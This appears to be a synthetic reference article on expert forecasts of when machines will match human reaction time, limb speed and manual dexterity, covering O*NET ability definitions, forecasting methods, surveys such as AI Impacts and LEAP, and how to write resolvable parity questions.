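# Expert forecasts of when machines will match human physical motor abilities

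## The three motor abilities and the people asked about them

Forecasts of machine motor ability are specialists' estimates of when machines will match people at controlling movement. The three main abilities are reaction time, speed of limb movement and manual dexterity. Parity is the point at which a machine performs as well as a stated human under stated conditions. That human is called the comparator and may be the median worker or the best performer. Most large panels have answered questions about tasks that use these abilities, such as folding laundry. A forecast for folding laundry is only indirect evidence about dexterity, and a forecast for a whole occupation is even less direct.

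### What the words cover

The usual definitions come from *Browse by Abilities* in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET describes occupations by the tasks workers do and by 52 human abilities. Ten of these abilities are psychomotor, meaning they affect how well a person can manipulate and control objects.

Reaction time is the ability to respond quickly to a signal, such as a sound or a light, with the hand, finger or foot. Speed of limb movement is the ability to move the arms and legs quickly. Manual dexterity is the ability to quickly move one hand, a hand and its arm, or both hands to grasp, manipulate or assemble objects. These definitions exclude choosing quickly between several movements in response to several signals, which is a separate ability called response orientation. They also exclude strength, stamina and balance, which belong to a different family,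 the physical abilities.

Manual dexterity also resembles three other abilities. Finger dexterity means making precisely coordinated finger movements with very small objects, such as starting a tiny nut on its bolt, whereas packing grapefruit into a crate takes manual dexterity. Arm-hand steadiness is the ability to keep the arm and hand steady, whether moving or still, as a decorator does when painting along the edge of a ceiling. It does not involve speed. Control precision is the ability to adjust the controls of a machine or vehicle quickly and repeatedly to exact positions, as a crane operator does with levers. In ordinary English, "dexterity" can mean either the manual or the finger kind, and a forecaster who thinks of watchmaking will probably name a later year than one who thinks of packing crates.

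The official ability definitions give such a forecaster little help. In a review of the database, the National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010) criticised them as very brief and added that some take considerable expertise in the psychology of individual differences to understand. Few of the computer scientists and economists on forecasting panels have that training.

### Where the list comes from

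Edwin Fleishman (1927–2021), an American industrial psychologist, spent much of his career sorting human performance into abilities. The team that designed O*NET in the 1990s adopted the taxonomy he and Reilly published in 1992. According to the National Research Council, it groups 52 specific abilities into 15 broader ones, and those into four. In this tradition, an ability is a person's fairly stable capability for a whole category of tasks. Psychologists infer abilities by giving many people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together.

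Fleishman also wanted to measure how much of each ability a job demands. *Development of Prototype Occupational Information Network Content Model* (Peterson, Mumford and colleagues, 1995) describes how he and his co-workers built the scales. Panels wrote more than 1,000 examples of familiar tasks that need a high, medium or low level of some ability. Other groups rated those tasks from 1 to 7, and the psychologists kept the tasks with the closest agreement as anchors. Anyone rating a new job compares it with these anchors. With 15 or more judges, reliability was typically 0.80 or higher, where 1 is perfect consistency. These studies show that people agree rather well about what jobs demand of people, but they don't test whether people can judge what a machine will do in 2040.

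Automation researchers adopted the list because it lets them turn a modest number of judgements about technology into scores for hundreds of occupations. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, trace the idea to work by Felten and colleagues in 2018 and apply it to robots. They used a language model to score how closely each of 16 robot capabilities relates to each of the 52 abilities. O*NET rates every ability in every occupation for importance, from 1 to 5, and for the level required, from 0 to 7. An ability's weight is the product of the two ratings, each divided by its maximum. If manual dexterity is rated 4 for importance and 3.5 for level in an occupation, its weight is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average over all abilities is the occupation's exposure to robotics, which Sartor and colleagues calculated for 774 occupations. The calculation includes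 no dates and leaves out technical readiness, cost and adoption, and they advise reading the result as an upper bound on where automation could affect work.

Margarita Kalamova, writing for the OECD, prefers to ask experts about occupational tasks rather than abilities, because tasks present a practical, real-world situation, whereas psychomotor abilities are abstract constructs. The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also used tasks, asking machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of those listed in O*NET. Tasks are easier to picture, but they require varied capabilities, as Kalamova also observes. A forecast for a task therefore does not show which ability the expert thought would hold the machine back.

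### A falling cup

A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.39 seconds. To catch it, a person has to notice the fall and start moving (reaction time), get a hand underneath (speed of limb movement) and close the fingers around the tumbling cup without knocking it away (manual dexterity).

The reaction and the arm movement must both fit into the time the cup takes to fall. If the reaction takes 0.2 seconds, the cup has already dropped 20 centimetres and 0.19 seconds remain. A hand that starts 40 centimetres away must then average about 2 metres per second and still arrive gently enough to grip. A quicker reaction would allow a slower arm, so a successful catch shows only that the combination was good enough, and a miss does not show which part failed. Catching also draws on other abilities, including rate control, which is the timing of one's movements to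 a moving object.

Psychologists can separate reaction from movement in the laboratory. The subject holds down a home button, releases it when a lamp lights, and then presses a second button next to the lamp. Reaction time runs from the lamp lighting to the release, and movement time runs from the release to the second press. The separation is imperfect because people can release the home button before they have finished deciding where to reach.

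In a person, the same nervous system and muscles serve all three abilities. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes a robot as a combination of separate components for sensing, computing and actuation (the motors and joints that move it). Engineers can improve one component without changing the others. The sensor that fires a car's airbag responds to a crash sooner than any driver could, but it has no limb to move. An arm with a suction cup at the end may be very fast but have almost no dexterity. A many-fingered hand may be mechanically capable of fine work, but its software may take seconds to plan each grasp.

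Fleishman's categories rest on correlations among human test scores, which may not hold for machines. A gripper that handles boxes well may fail with cloth, though both tasks count as manual dexterity. A single year for "motor parity" would therefore combine at least three dates, and the date for dexterity would still depend on the objects handled.

### What it means to forecast a year

A forecast that gives only a single year, such as 2040, leaves out most of what a planner needs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) treats a forecast as a cumulative probability distribution, which gives the probability that the event will have happened by each future year. The curve starts near zero and can never fall. The median is the year in which it reaches 50%, and the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before that year as after it. There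 is a 10% chance that the event will have happened by the year at the 10% point, and a 10% chance that it still won't have happened by the year at the 90% point.

An invented forecast for the cup might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. The ten years from 2030 to 2040 then hold 40% of the probability, as much as the thirty years after them. Lopsided curves like this are natural for an event that cannot happen earlier than now but can be delayed almost indefinitely. Someone who has to be ready for early arrival should plan around 2030, while someone about to build a factory that makes sense only if robots can do the work should consider 2070 carefully.

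The curve need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen. Some questions therefore have two parts: the probability that the event happens at all before some distant year, and the date if it does. The second answer is easy to mistake for the overall median. If a forecaster gives parity a 70% chance of ever arriving, and a median date of 2045 if it does, the probability of parity by 2045 is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The overall median is later, in the year when the conditional curve reaches about 71%.

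"Median" can also describe a position within a panel. "The median expert" is the person whose answer falls in the middle when the panel's answers are ranked, and that answer may be a probability or a percentage instead of a year. "The median forecast" in a report may therefore mean the midpoint of one person's uncertainty, the midpoint of a crowd's answers, or the middle of many individual midpoints.

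### Four ways of collecting forecasts

The simplest method is a one-off survey. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported the spread of opinion. Such a survey is cheap and can reach thousands of people, but the respondents never learn what the others know, and nobody asks them later whether they have changed their minds.

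The Delphi method surveys experts in rounds. They answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, often with reasons attached, and may then revise their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as iterative, anonymous feedback. Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a famous professor. Georgia Tech's *Robots in Society* (2025), a prospectus for sponsors, proposes a Delphi panel on life with robots up to the year 2125. The method's weakness is that answers may converge because people learned something or because they disliked being the outlier, and the final numbers look the same in both cases.

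In a repeated panel, organisers question the same people over months or years so that they can compare each person's new answers with the old ones. The design doesn't require organisers to give panellists feedback, but if they publish each round's results, panellists can read them before the next round.

A forecasting tournament scores people on accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. People with a strong record in such contests are called superforecasters. The term refers to the top level of human forecasters, and *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it does not mean someone who is always right. Forecasts can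 be scored only once the outcomes are known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on existential risk in 2022 and had its first accuracy results in September 2025. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on advanced AI. When an event may be decades away, a tournament can score only forecasts of nearer milestones.

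### The AI Impacts surveys and LEAP

Two series of surveys supply most of the large-scale evidence used here. Katja Grace led the older one at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In May and June 2016, she and her colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The questions covered 32 AI milestones, several occupations including truck driver and surgeon, and the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

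Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the two later rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The first ran from June to August 2022 and drew 738 respondents from the same two conferences (NIPS had by then become NeurIPS). The second, in October 2023, drew 2,778 from six publication venues. Each round was a separate survey of recent authors, so the series does not track a fixed panel. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks, but each respondent received only four, which left only about 250 estimates per task. A handful of the tasks are physical, though none is a psychomotor ability in isolation: folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions, wiring a house, and running a five-kilometre city race on two legs.

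The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to question its members every month for three years. When the institute publicly announced the panel that November, it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer alongside them. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves.

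Those waves dealt with the general pace of AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel had also answered a wave on robotics by the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, and then returned to a question from the first. The 339 experts do not include a separate group of roboticists, and the AI Impacts surveys recruited through machine-learning and general AI venues, so neither series reports roboticists' opinions separately.

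## Writing a question that can be settled

A forecast of parity can prove right or wrong only if someone has written down in advance what the machine must do, under which conditions, and who will check. These requirements are called resolution criteria. Changing one can move the expected date by years, so two panels that seem to disagree about technology may have answered different questions.

### Choices that move the date

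The organiser has to choose whether to ask about an ability, a task or an occupation. Forecasters usually give abilities the earliest dates, since a machine can pass a reaction test without being able to do anything useful. A task draws on several abilities, and machines can't do it until they have them all, unless engineers find a way round one, as they did with dishwashers, which spray plates instead of scrubbing them. An occupation can't be automated until machines can do its hardest task. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys gave far later dates for automating every occupation than for automating every task.

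The question also needs a comparator, meaning the people the machine has to match. A machine will probably match a five-year-old before it matches the median worker, and the median worker before the best performer. Even the organisers of careful surveys can be inconsistent about this. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at non-physical work, but a footnote in its announcement gives the standard as "the top human performance". The comparator also needs a date, such as warehouse workers as they were in 2025, because workers may get faster with better tools.

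In a structured setting, objects arrive in known positions and the lighting never changes. An unstructured setting moves the date later because the machine must handle whatever it finds. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of progress that AI might reach by 2030, ranging from a slow scenario in which robots can unload dishwashers in some homes to a rapid one in which they can help in any home or factory in the world.

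If any machine may qualify, a special-purpose one will probably match humans first. An airbag sensor might win on reaction time and a packing arm on speed, and a lenient judge could then declare parity in both, although neither machine has both abilities. If one unmodified machine must pass every test, the date can be no earlier than that of the hardest test. It may be later, because a design that helps with one test can hurt in another. For example, a light arm moves quickly, but a hand full of motors makes it heavier.

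Requiring a machine to match human speed, reliability and cost makes the forecast date later. A robot that takes ten minutes to fold a shirt does not match a laundry worker. A job of 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds only 82% of the time (0.99^20). Reliability also takes many trials to prove. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure. Karger and colleagues count a capability as achieved only if AI can do the work as cheaply and as reliably as people do today. LEAP's 2025 version of the scenarios compared computational cost with a professional's salary, which works for software but leaves out the price of the robot.

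Some benchmarks merge several requirements into one number. Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, score each of 18 hand tasks by the formula

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed.

Correctness runs from 0 to 1, and speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time. A person who finishes in the average time scores 1. A robot that finishes but takes four times as long scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. Scores above 1 count as superhuman. The speed term has no ceiling, so a robot that got 90% of the way at 1.5 times human speed would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.02, if the tester credits speed on an unfinished attempt. A forecasting question that uses such a score should therefore set separate minimums for correctness and speed.

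Allowing remote operation brings the date forward, because a person does the seeing and deciding. In the experiments of Liconti and colleagues, an operator wearing motion-capture gloves steered the robot hand. The same hand scored lower when an Apple Vision Pro headset tracked the operator's fingers instead, mainly because some fingers were hidden from the headset. The score therefore measures the hand, the interface and the operator together, as the researchers acknowledge. A parity question should ban human control during the test but allow it in training. According to the roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, people teach a robot a task by operating it remotely hundreds of times, and the robot then does the task itself.

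Finally, the organiser decides whether one success is enough or whether people must be able to buy the machine. Accepting a single filmed success gives the earliest date, partly because nobody has to publish the failed attempts. Requiring commercial sale makes the date later, because the machine must also be manufactured and approved as safe, and companies may see no market for it.

Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a page on a public forecasting website, lists old estimates that show how far apart the forecast dates for different questions can be. Forecasters expected a machine to match a kindergartner at LEGO construction in March 2027 (219 forecasters) and a reliable general household robot in August 2032 (53 forecasters). They expected a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy unassisted to be on sale to the public in July 2041 (18 forecasters). The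 questions differ in their tasks, criteria and number of forecasters, so the 14-year spread does not isolate the effect of any one choice.

### How quick and how dexterous people are

A question that compares machines with people needs a measured human baseline. Woods and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults with a visual signal and found an average response time of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting equipment delays. The average rose by about half a millisecond per year of age. People respond to sounds a few hundredths of a second sooner than to lights, so a question about reaction time has to specify the signal.

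Human limb speed depends on the movement and how it is measured. In a smooth reach from one point to another, the hand's peak speed is a little under twice its average speed. Catching the falling cup requires an average speed of about 2 metres per second, so the peak is nearly 4. Trained athletes are much faster. *Biomechanics of the head for Olympic boxer punches to the face* (Walilko, Viano and Bir, 2005) reports an average fist speed of about 9 metres per second. A limb-speed question should name the movement, the distance, and whether the tester records peak speed or total time.

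Therapists and employers already have standard tests of dexterity. In the Box and Block Test, the subject has 60 seconds to move 2.5-centimetre wooden cubes one at a time over a partition. *Adult Norms for the Box and Block Test of Manual Dexterity* (Mathiowetz et al., 1985) reports that men aged 20 to 24 moved an average of 88 blocks with the right hand, with a standard deviation of about 9, and that men aged 75 and over moved 63. If the younger men's scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth move about 100 blocks or more. A machine that moves 70 would therefore beat the average man aged 75 or over but fall well short of the average man aged 20 to 24.

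The Purdue Pegboard would be a poor way to settle a question about manual dexterity, because its small parts make it largely a test of finger dexterity, in O*NET's terms. The subject takes thin metal pins from a cup and sets them in a row of holes. Healthy young adults usually place about 15 to 17 in 30 seconds with their preferred hand. In another part of the test, the subject assembles pins, washers and collars with both hands for a minute.

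Block-moving tests are informative about people because someone who is quick with blocks is usually good with cups and parcels too. But a company could build a machine that moves blocks quickly and can do nothing else. A parity question that relies on a human test therefore needs some protection against machines designed only to pass it.

### Three complete questions

The example questions below share some conditions. The machine is compared with the median of 100 adults aged 20 to 64, whom the laboratory tests on the same apparatus. The machine senses everything through its own cameras, with no wire from the apparatus, and nobody controls it during a test. The same machine must take all three tests, and its hardware and software must not change between them. An independent laboratory runs the tests and publishes the full film and timings by 31 December 2035. If no laboratory has run them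 by then, the question is void.

The last condition matters because, if a missing test counted as "no", panellists would partly be forecasting whether anyone will pay for a test.

> **Reaction time.** Will a machine respond to a light at least as quickly as the comparator? The machine holds down a home button with one finger. A lamp lights after a random wait of one to four seconds, and the machine releases the button. Its median time over 100 trials must be no longer than the human median. In 20 more trials, mixed in at random, the lamp stays dark, and the machine may release the button in at most one of them.

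A loose version would be "Will robots react as fast as people?" An engineer could say they already do, since a light sensor wired to a switch responds in a few thousandths of a second. A sceptic could say they never will, because somebody can always find a surprise that a robot handles more slowly than a person, but that objection concerns response orientation, or choosing between movements, rather than reaction time. The dark trials stop a machine from winning by guessing when the lamp will light. Even the strict version is probably within reach of current cameras and motors, so a panel should give it an early date.

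> **Speed of limb movement.** Will a machine move a hand and a foot at least as quickly as the comparator? The machine moves its hand 40 centimetres from a home button to a second button 3 centimetres wide. In a separate test, it moves a foot 30 centimetres from one pedal to another. It knows each target in advance. The clock runs from the release of the first button or pedal to the press of the second, and a press harder than 50 newtons counts as a miss. Over 100 trials with each limb, the machine's median time and number of misses must be no higher than the human medians.

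"Will a robot move its limbs as fast as a human?" has the same defect. Packing robots with light arms have long reached about 10 metres per second, roughly the speed of an Olympic boxer's fist, so one judge could close the question today. Another could keep it open indefinitely by pointing to a baseball pitcher, whose hand moves faster, and then to other athletes. The force limit excludes arms that reach the button quickly but smash it, which a person would not do. The foot test follows from O*NET's definition, which covers legs as well as arms, and it excludes most factory robots. An organiser who cares only about factories should drop this test and expect an earlier date.

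> **Manual dexterity.** Will a machine match the comparator at moving objects by hand? Using one hand, the machine takes the Box and Block Test under the usual rules, then has 60 seconds to move as many as it can of 150 mixed objects over a similar partition. The objects include fruit, folded cloth and small bottles, and the machine's makers must not have seen them beforehand. A damaged object scores nothing. The machine must reach the human median in at least nine of ten runs of each test.

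"Will a robot hand be as dexterous as a human hand?" is harder to settle, even though it sounds like the same question. Someone who has watched a robot fold laundry may say yes, while a watchmaker may never agree. Testing with unfamiliar objects keeps a machine built only for blocks from passing, and this condition probably adds more years to the forecast than any other here.

Criteria can also be precise without statistics. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, proposed several events in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. In one, somebody drops a ring with at least two keys and a keychain into the robot's palm, and the robot must turn the right key in a lock without putting the keys down. Any viewer can tell from an uncut film whether the robot succeeded, but whether it matched a person depends on how much time and how many failures the judge allows.

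### What happened when the OECD asked experts to rate tasks

The OECD ran into these problems when it tried to measure what AI and robots could already do. Its *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports two exploratory studies from 2022. In July, 12 computer scientists, four of them with robotics expertise, rated 13 tasks from German and American performance tests for six occupations. They answered on a scale from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). An average of 35% for a manicure therefore means that the panel leaned towards no, not that a robot could do a third of the manicure.

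The experts complained that they had to guess what some tasks involved. One task called for a three-dimensional computer model of a part without specifying the part, which could have been a cup or a car. Some experts searched the internet to find out what a cosmetologist or a nurse does. Tasks with short descriptions mostly received higher ratings. For example, a briefly described manicure task got 35%, while a fully described chemical hair-waving task got 19%. The short description may have made the work look easier than it is, but a manicure may also be easier and safer than using chemicals on somebody's head. The study cannot separate the two explanations.

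The experts also differed from one another, with individual averages over the 13 tasks ranging from 30% to 73%. The OECD reports "full consensus" on nine tasks, but it counted just seven matching answers out of 12 as consensus.

For the September study, the organisers added videos and fuller job analyses. They also selected the capabilities each task needs from a list of 18, each with three performance levels, and asked the experts to rate them. The experts found the categories unclear and the levels ambiguous, especially about what counted as human level, so the scale was now vague instead of the tasks. Their comments on surroundings were more helpful. They said that structured, rule-based settings favour automation and unpredictable ones hinder it, and an organiser can write such conditions into a question.

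### The case for a common benchmark

Many of these difficulties would shrink if everyone tested robot hands the same way. *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* points out that two laboratories may mean different things by "grasp", "success" or "dexterity". Liconti and colleagues give the example of two human-like hands, described in *Nature Communications*, that have only one measurement in common, the space their fingers can reach.

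Ryu, Ahn and Cho (2026), in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, argue that a field improves what its researchers can measure together, as computer vision did after they adopted the image collection ImageNet. They propose a benchmark called DexBench, which classifies every task by the difficulty of the object and the skills the task demands. Objects range from rigid parts, the easiest, to soft or unpredictable materials, the hardest. The five skills are finding a grip that holds, placing contact accurately, acting at the right instant, sensing force, and breaking a job into steps so that the robot can recover from a failure. Lifting a box off a shelf needs one of these skills, while folding clothes needs all five. The proposal reduces work in manufacturing, logistics and services to 18 basic tasks and about 80 test cases.

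All three proposers work for RLWRLD, a company that develops dexterous robots, so they have an interest in how buyers measure dexterity. Their claim that the field has no shared measure is fair. Tests exist, but researchers have not agreed to use one of them. Participants at a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, were already discussing the need for dexterity tests in 2014, and Liconti and colleagues review three earlier benchmarks, one with 50 tasks. Ryu and colleagues themselves write that a benchmark's value comes from adoption.

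Forecasters also need a benchmark to have a human score. The article on DexBench does not give one. The benchmark of Liconti and colleagues has one, and any laboratory can 3D-print the apparatus, but the score is the average of only six people. None of its tasks involves tossing or pushing. It could settle a question about handling objects within the hand if somebody first tested many more people.

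### Working back from jobs to abilities

Some researchers collect judgements about tasks or occupations rather than abilities, then use a statistical model to infer which abilities machines can replace.

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, surveyed 156 experts in machine learning, robotics and AI. Each expert rated five tasks from each of five occupations on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). The 4,599 answers covered tasks from 70 occupations. The researchers combined them by giving more weight to experts who tended to agree with the others. They then trained a model to predict the combined rating from O*NET's scores for skills, knowledge and abilities, and applied it to 2,067 kinds of work activity. The experts rated only what technology could do at the time, so the results don't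 include dates by which tasks might become automatable.

O*NET scores abilities for whole occupations, not single tasks, so Duckworth and colleagues gave each task its occupation's scores. A surgeon's paperwork therefore gets the same manual-dexterity score as the surgeon's stitching. Averaging similar tasks across occupations only partly fixes this. The best model came within half a point of the experts' rating for 64.5% of activities. Always guessing the overall average came that close for 57.5%, so the ability scores and the rest of O*NET's data added only seven percentage points.

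The robotics exposure index by Sartor and colleagues works in the other direction, from robot capabilities to abilities and then to occupations. A language model rated the link between each capability and each ability 20 times, five times in each of four roles, including robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Manual dexterity got the highest possible score for its link with handling complex objects, but this doesn't show that any robot can handle them. Hand sewers rank among the five most exposed occupations, although cloth is one of the hardest materials for robots to handle. Removing any single capability leaves the ranking of occupations largely unchanged, so the ranking is of little use for identifying which ability would hold machines back.

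In *Automation and the changing nature of work*, Josten and Lordan (2022) used a regression to find which O*NET abilities go with automatable occupations. They took the occupation labels from their earlier classification, for which they had searched Google's patent and news pages for each occupation's name together with "robot", "automation" or "artificial intelligence". Occupations with many hits counted as automatable. A positive coefficient in the regression marks an ability that they expect automation to make redundant, and a negative one marks an ability that they expect to gain value.

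| Ability | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | +2.509 |
| Finger dexterity | +2.169 |
| Manual dexterity | 0 |
| Speed of limb movement | −1.118 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | −3.587 |

This is nearly the reverse of what someone who knows robots would expect, because holding an arm steady is what factory robots do best and delicate finger work is among the things they do worst. Josten and Lordan attribute the pattern to machines taking over abilities that rely on repeatable actions, but keeping an arm still looks at least as repeatable as assembling tiny parts.

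A better explanation is that the regression has little information for separating the effects of abilities whose scores rise and fall together. Jobs that need nimble fingers, for example, usually need steady hands too. The regression can give one ability a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one, and the two mostly cancel. The lasso, the type of regression used here, also sets some coefficients to exactly zero, often because related abilities already provide the same information. The zero for manual dexterity is therefore not evidence that it is irrelevant. The regression uses 2.7 million survey records, but everyone in an occupation has the same label, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of occupations. That is not many for a model with roughly 60 abilities, so the reported fit of 97% is weaker evidence than it seems.

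A larger obstacle is that automation often removes the need for an ability. A machine can place components on circuit boards without having fingers, and so replace a worker who needed nimble ones. An occupation that requires high finger dexterity can therefore be labeled "automatable" even though no machine has come close to matching a human hand. Such inferences may help show which jobs will change, but they can't establish when machines will match a human ability, so a panel that wants that date has to ask for it directly.

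### How LEAP worded its scenarios for 2030

Precise criteria do not help if respondents or readers misunderstand the question. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of its own panellists would then choose each scenario as the best match. In the first version of their report, released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics soon pointed out that the experts had forecast shares of a vote, not the probability of each scenario.

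Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% to choose it if it is not. The average share she should expect is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%, not 20%. She should answer 26% if the organisers penalise the squared error, as LEAP did, but 10%, the share she thinks most likely, if they penalise the absolute error. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panellist later said he had misread the question. Nobody can now tell how many panellists answered with a share and how many with a probability.

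The critics also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one had household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional human help. An expert who expected less could only choose "slow" as the nearest match, because there was no lower option.

The institute designed the question this way so that the forecasts could be scored. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. One of the report's authors also replied that several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. Both points are reasonable, but the institute still corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

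Later surveys avoided this problem. Karger and colleagues asked respondents directly for their own probability of each scenario, and economists on average gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. That question is clear, but organisers can no longer score the answers by counting votes. In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute kept the vote and asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Because a majority will either agree by then or not, the answer is a true probability, and the organisers can still score it.

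## Choosing the panel and asking for probabilities

The date a panel predicts depends on who is on the panel and how the organisers ask the question. In several surveys between 2012 and 2023, organisers asked different groups the same question, or asked similar groups different forms of it. Most of these surveys were about AI in general rather than movement, and their forecasts are now out of date, but they give a fair idea of how much the choice of panel can change the answer.

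### Who counts as an expert on machine movement

Robotics engineers know how robots fail and which faults are expensive to fix. Some also know about machines that their employers have not announced, but they may not be free to discuss them. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe how the OECD collected expert judgements about AI, found that people in industry often feel uncomfortable on such panels because of business secrecy. Engineers at robot companies also have the largest financial stake in the answer. According to State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, investors put roughly $3 billion into humanoid robots in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024. A company that wants some of that money needs to give a date that its investors are willing to wait for. A university roboticist applying for a grant does best with a date that is near, but not so near that funders consider the problem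 solved.

Machine-learning researchers know how quickly learning methods are improving and what more data might achieve. Few of them have replaced a worn tendon in a robot hand, so they may underestimate how difficult the hardware is. Forecasting early dates also makes their field look important, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field.

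Ergonomists study how people move and work. They can describe what a packer's hands do during a shift, and engineers and computer scientists know least about this human side of the comparison. Baret and colleagues explain that the OECD faced this gap with its occupational tests and needed specialists such as industrial psychologists to clarify what a task involves for a person. But ergonomists have no special knowledge of motors or software, and those who earn a living by redesigning jobs for people may prefer to think that those jobs will last.

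Economists know about wages, prices and how slowly firms replace equipment. This helps them forecast when a machine will be on sale at a competitive price, but hardly helps them forecast when one will match humans in a laboratory test of reaction time. Economists stand to gain mostly attention from their forecasts. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 working paper, which put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation, has more than 10,000 citations, according to *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023).

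Superforecasters are practised at turning scattered evidence into probabilities, and their reputations depend on being right, whether the date turns out to be early or late. The incentive to be accurate is weaker for a date as distant as 2060, and superforecasters also have to learn about robotics from other people.

An organiser can't remove these interests but can disclose them by listing each panellist's employer, funding and relevant investments. The mix of expertise should also depend on the question. Engineers alone could probably answer the reaction-time question. Hardware and learning methods may both limit machines' dexterity, so a panel on dexterity needs experts in each, and an ergonomist to check the human baseline.

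### Experts and readers of a news site

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) compared three groups in January and February 2017: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The respondents classified 70 occupations as at risk or not at risk of automation in the next two decades. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Walsh defined HLMI as a computer that can match a typical person in most professions. The AI Impacts surveys use the same name for a higher standard that covers every task.

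| Group | Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 10% chance of HLMI (median) | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups nearly agreed, and the small difference in their occupation counts could easily be due to chance. The readers expected HLMI more than twenty years sooner than either expert group. The experts' 90% dates are less reliable than the other dates because the last year on the list of options was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". A median of 2118 therefore depends on an assumption about where "after 2100" ends.

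Walsh attributes the gap to experts' caution. Part of it may come from how the readers were recruited. They had just read an article about a program beating top poker players, which also discussed Frey and Osborne's report and invited them to take the survey. Their median answer was 37 occupations at risk, the same number that Frey and Osborne had labelled at risk. The match may be a coincidence, but people recruited through an article about automation are a poor sample of the public.

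Similar HLMI forecasts would also not show that roboticists and AI researchers are interchangeable on a panel about hands, because HLMI covers most professions and two experts can give the same year while one worries about dexterity and the other about common sense. Grace and colleagues, who got a similar date from machine-learning researchers in 2016, allow that expert groups may differ on other topics. Walsh's survey had no separate question on dexterity or any other physical ability.

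### Housework in Britain and Japan

Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked about work that is more physical. Between September 2020 and June 2021, 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan considered 17 kinds of housework and care, and estimated what percentage of the time people now spend on each could be automated within five and within ten years. Their answers are therefore shares of time, not probabilities or dates.

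The ten-year average was 39%. Figures for individual tasks ranged from 59% for grocery shopping, much of which needs no robot, to 21% for physical childcare. The figure was 44% for ironing and folding and 29% for making and mending clothes.

Experts in the UK gave an average ten-year estimate of 42%, about 17% higher than the 36% average in Japan. The article's discussion describes the British ten-year estimates as 33% higher, but that figure fits the five-year averages of 32% and 24%.

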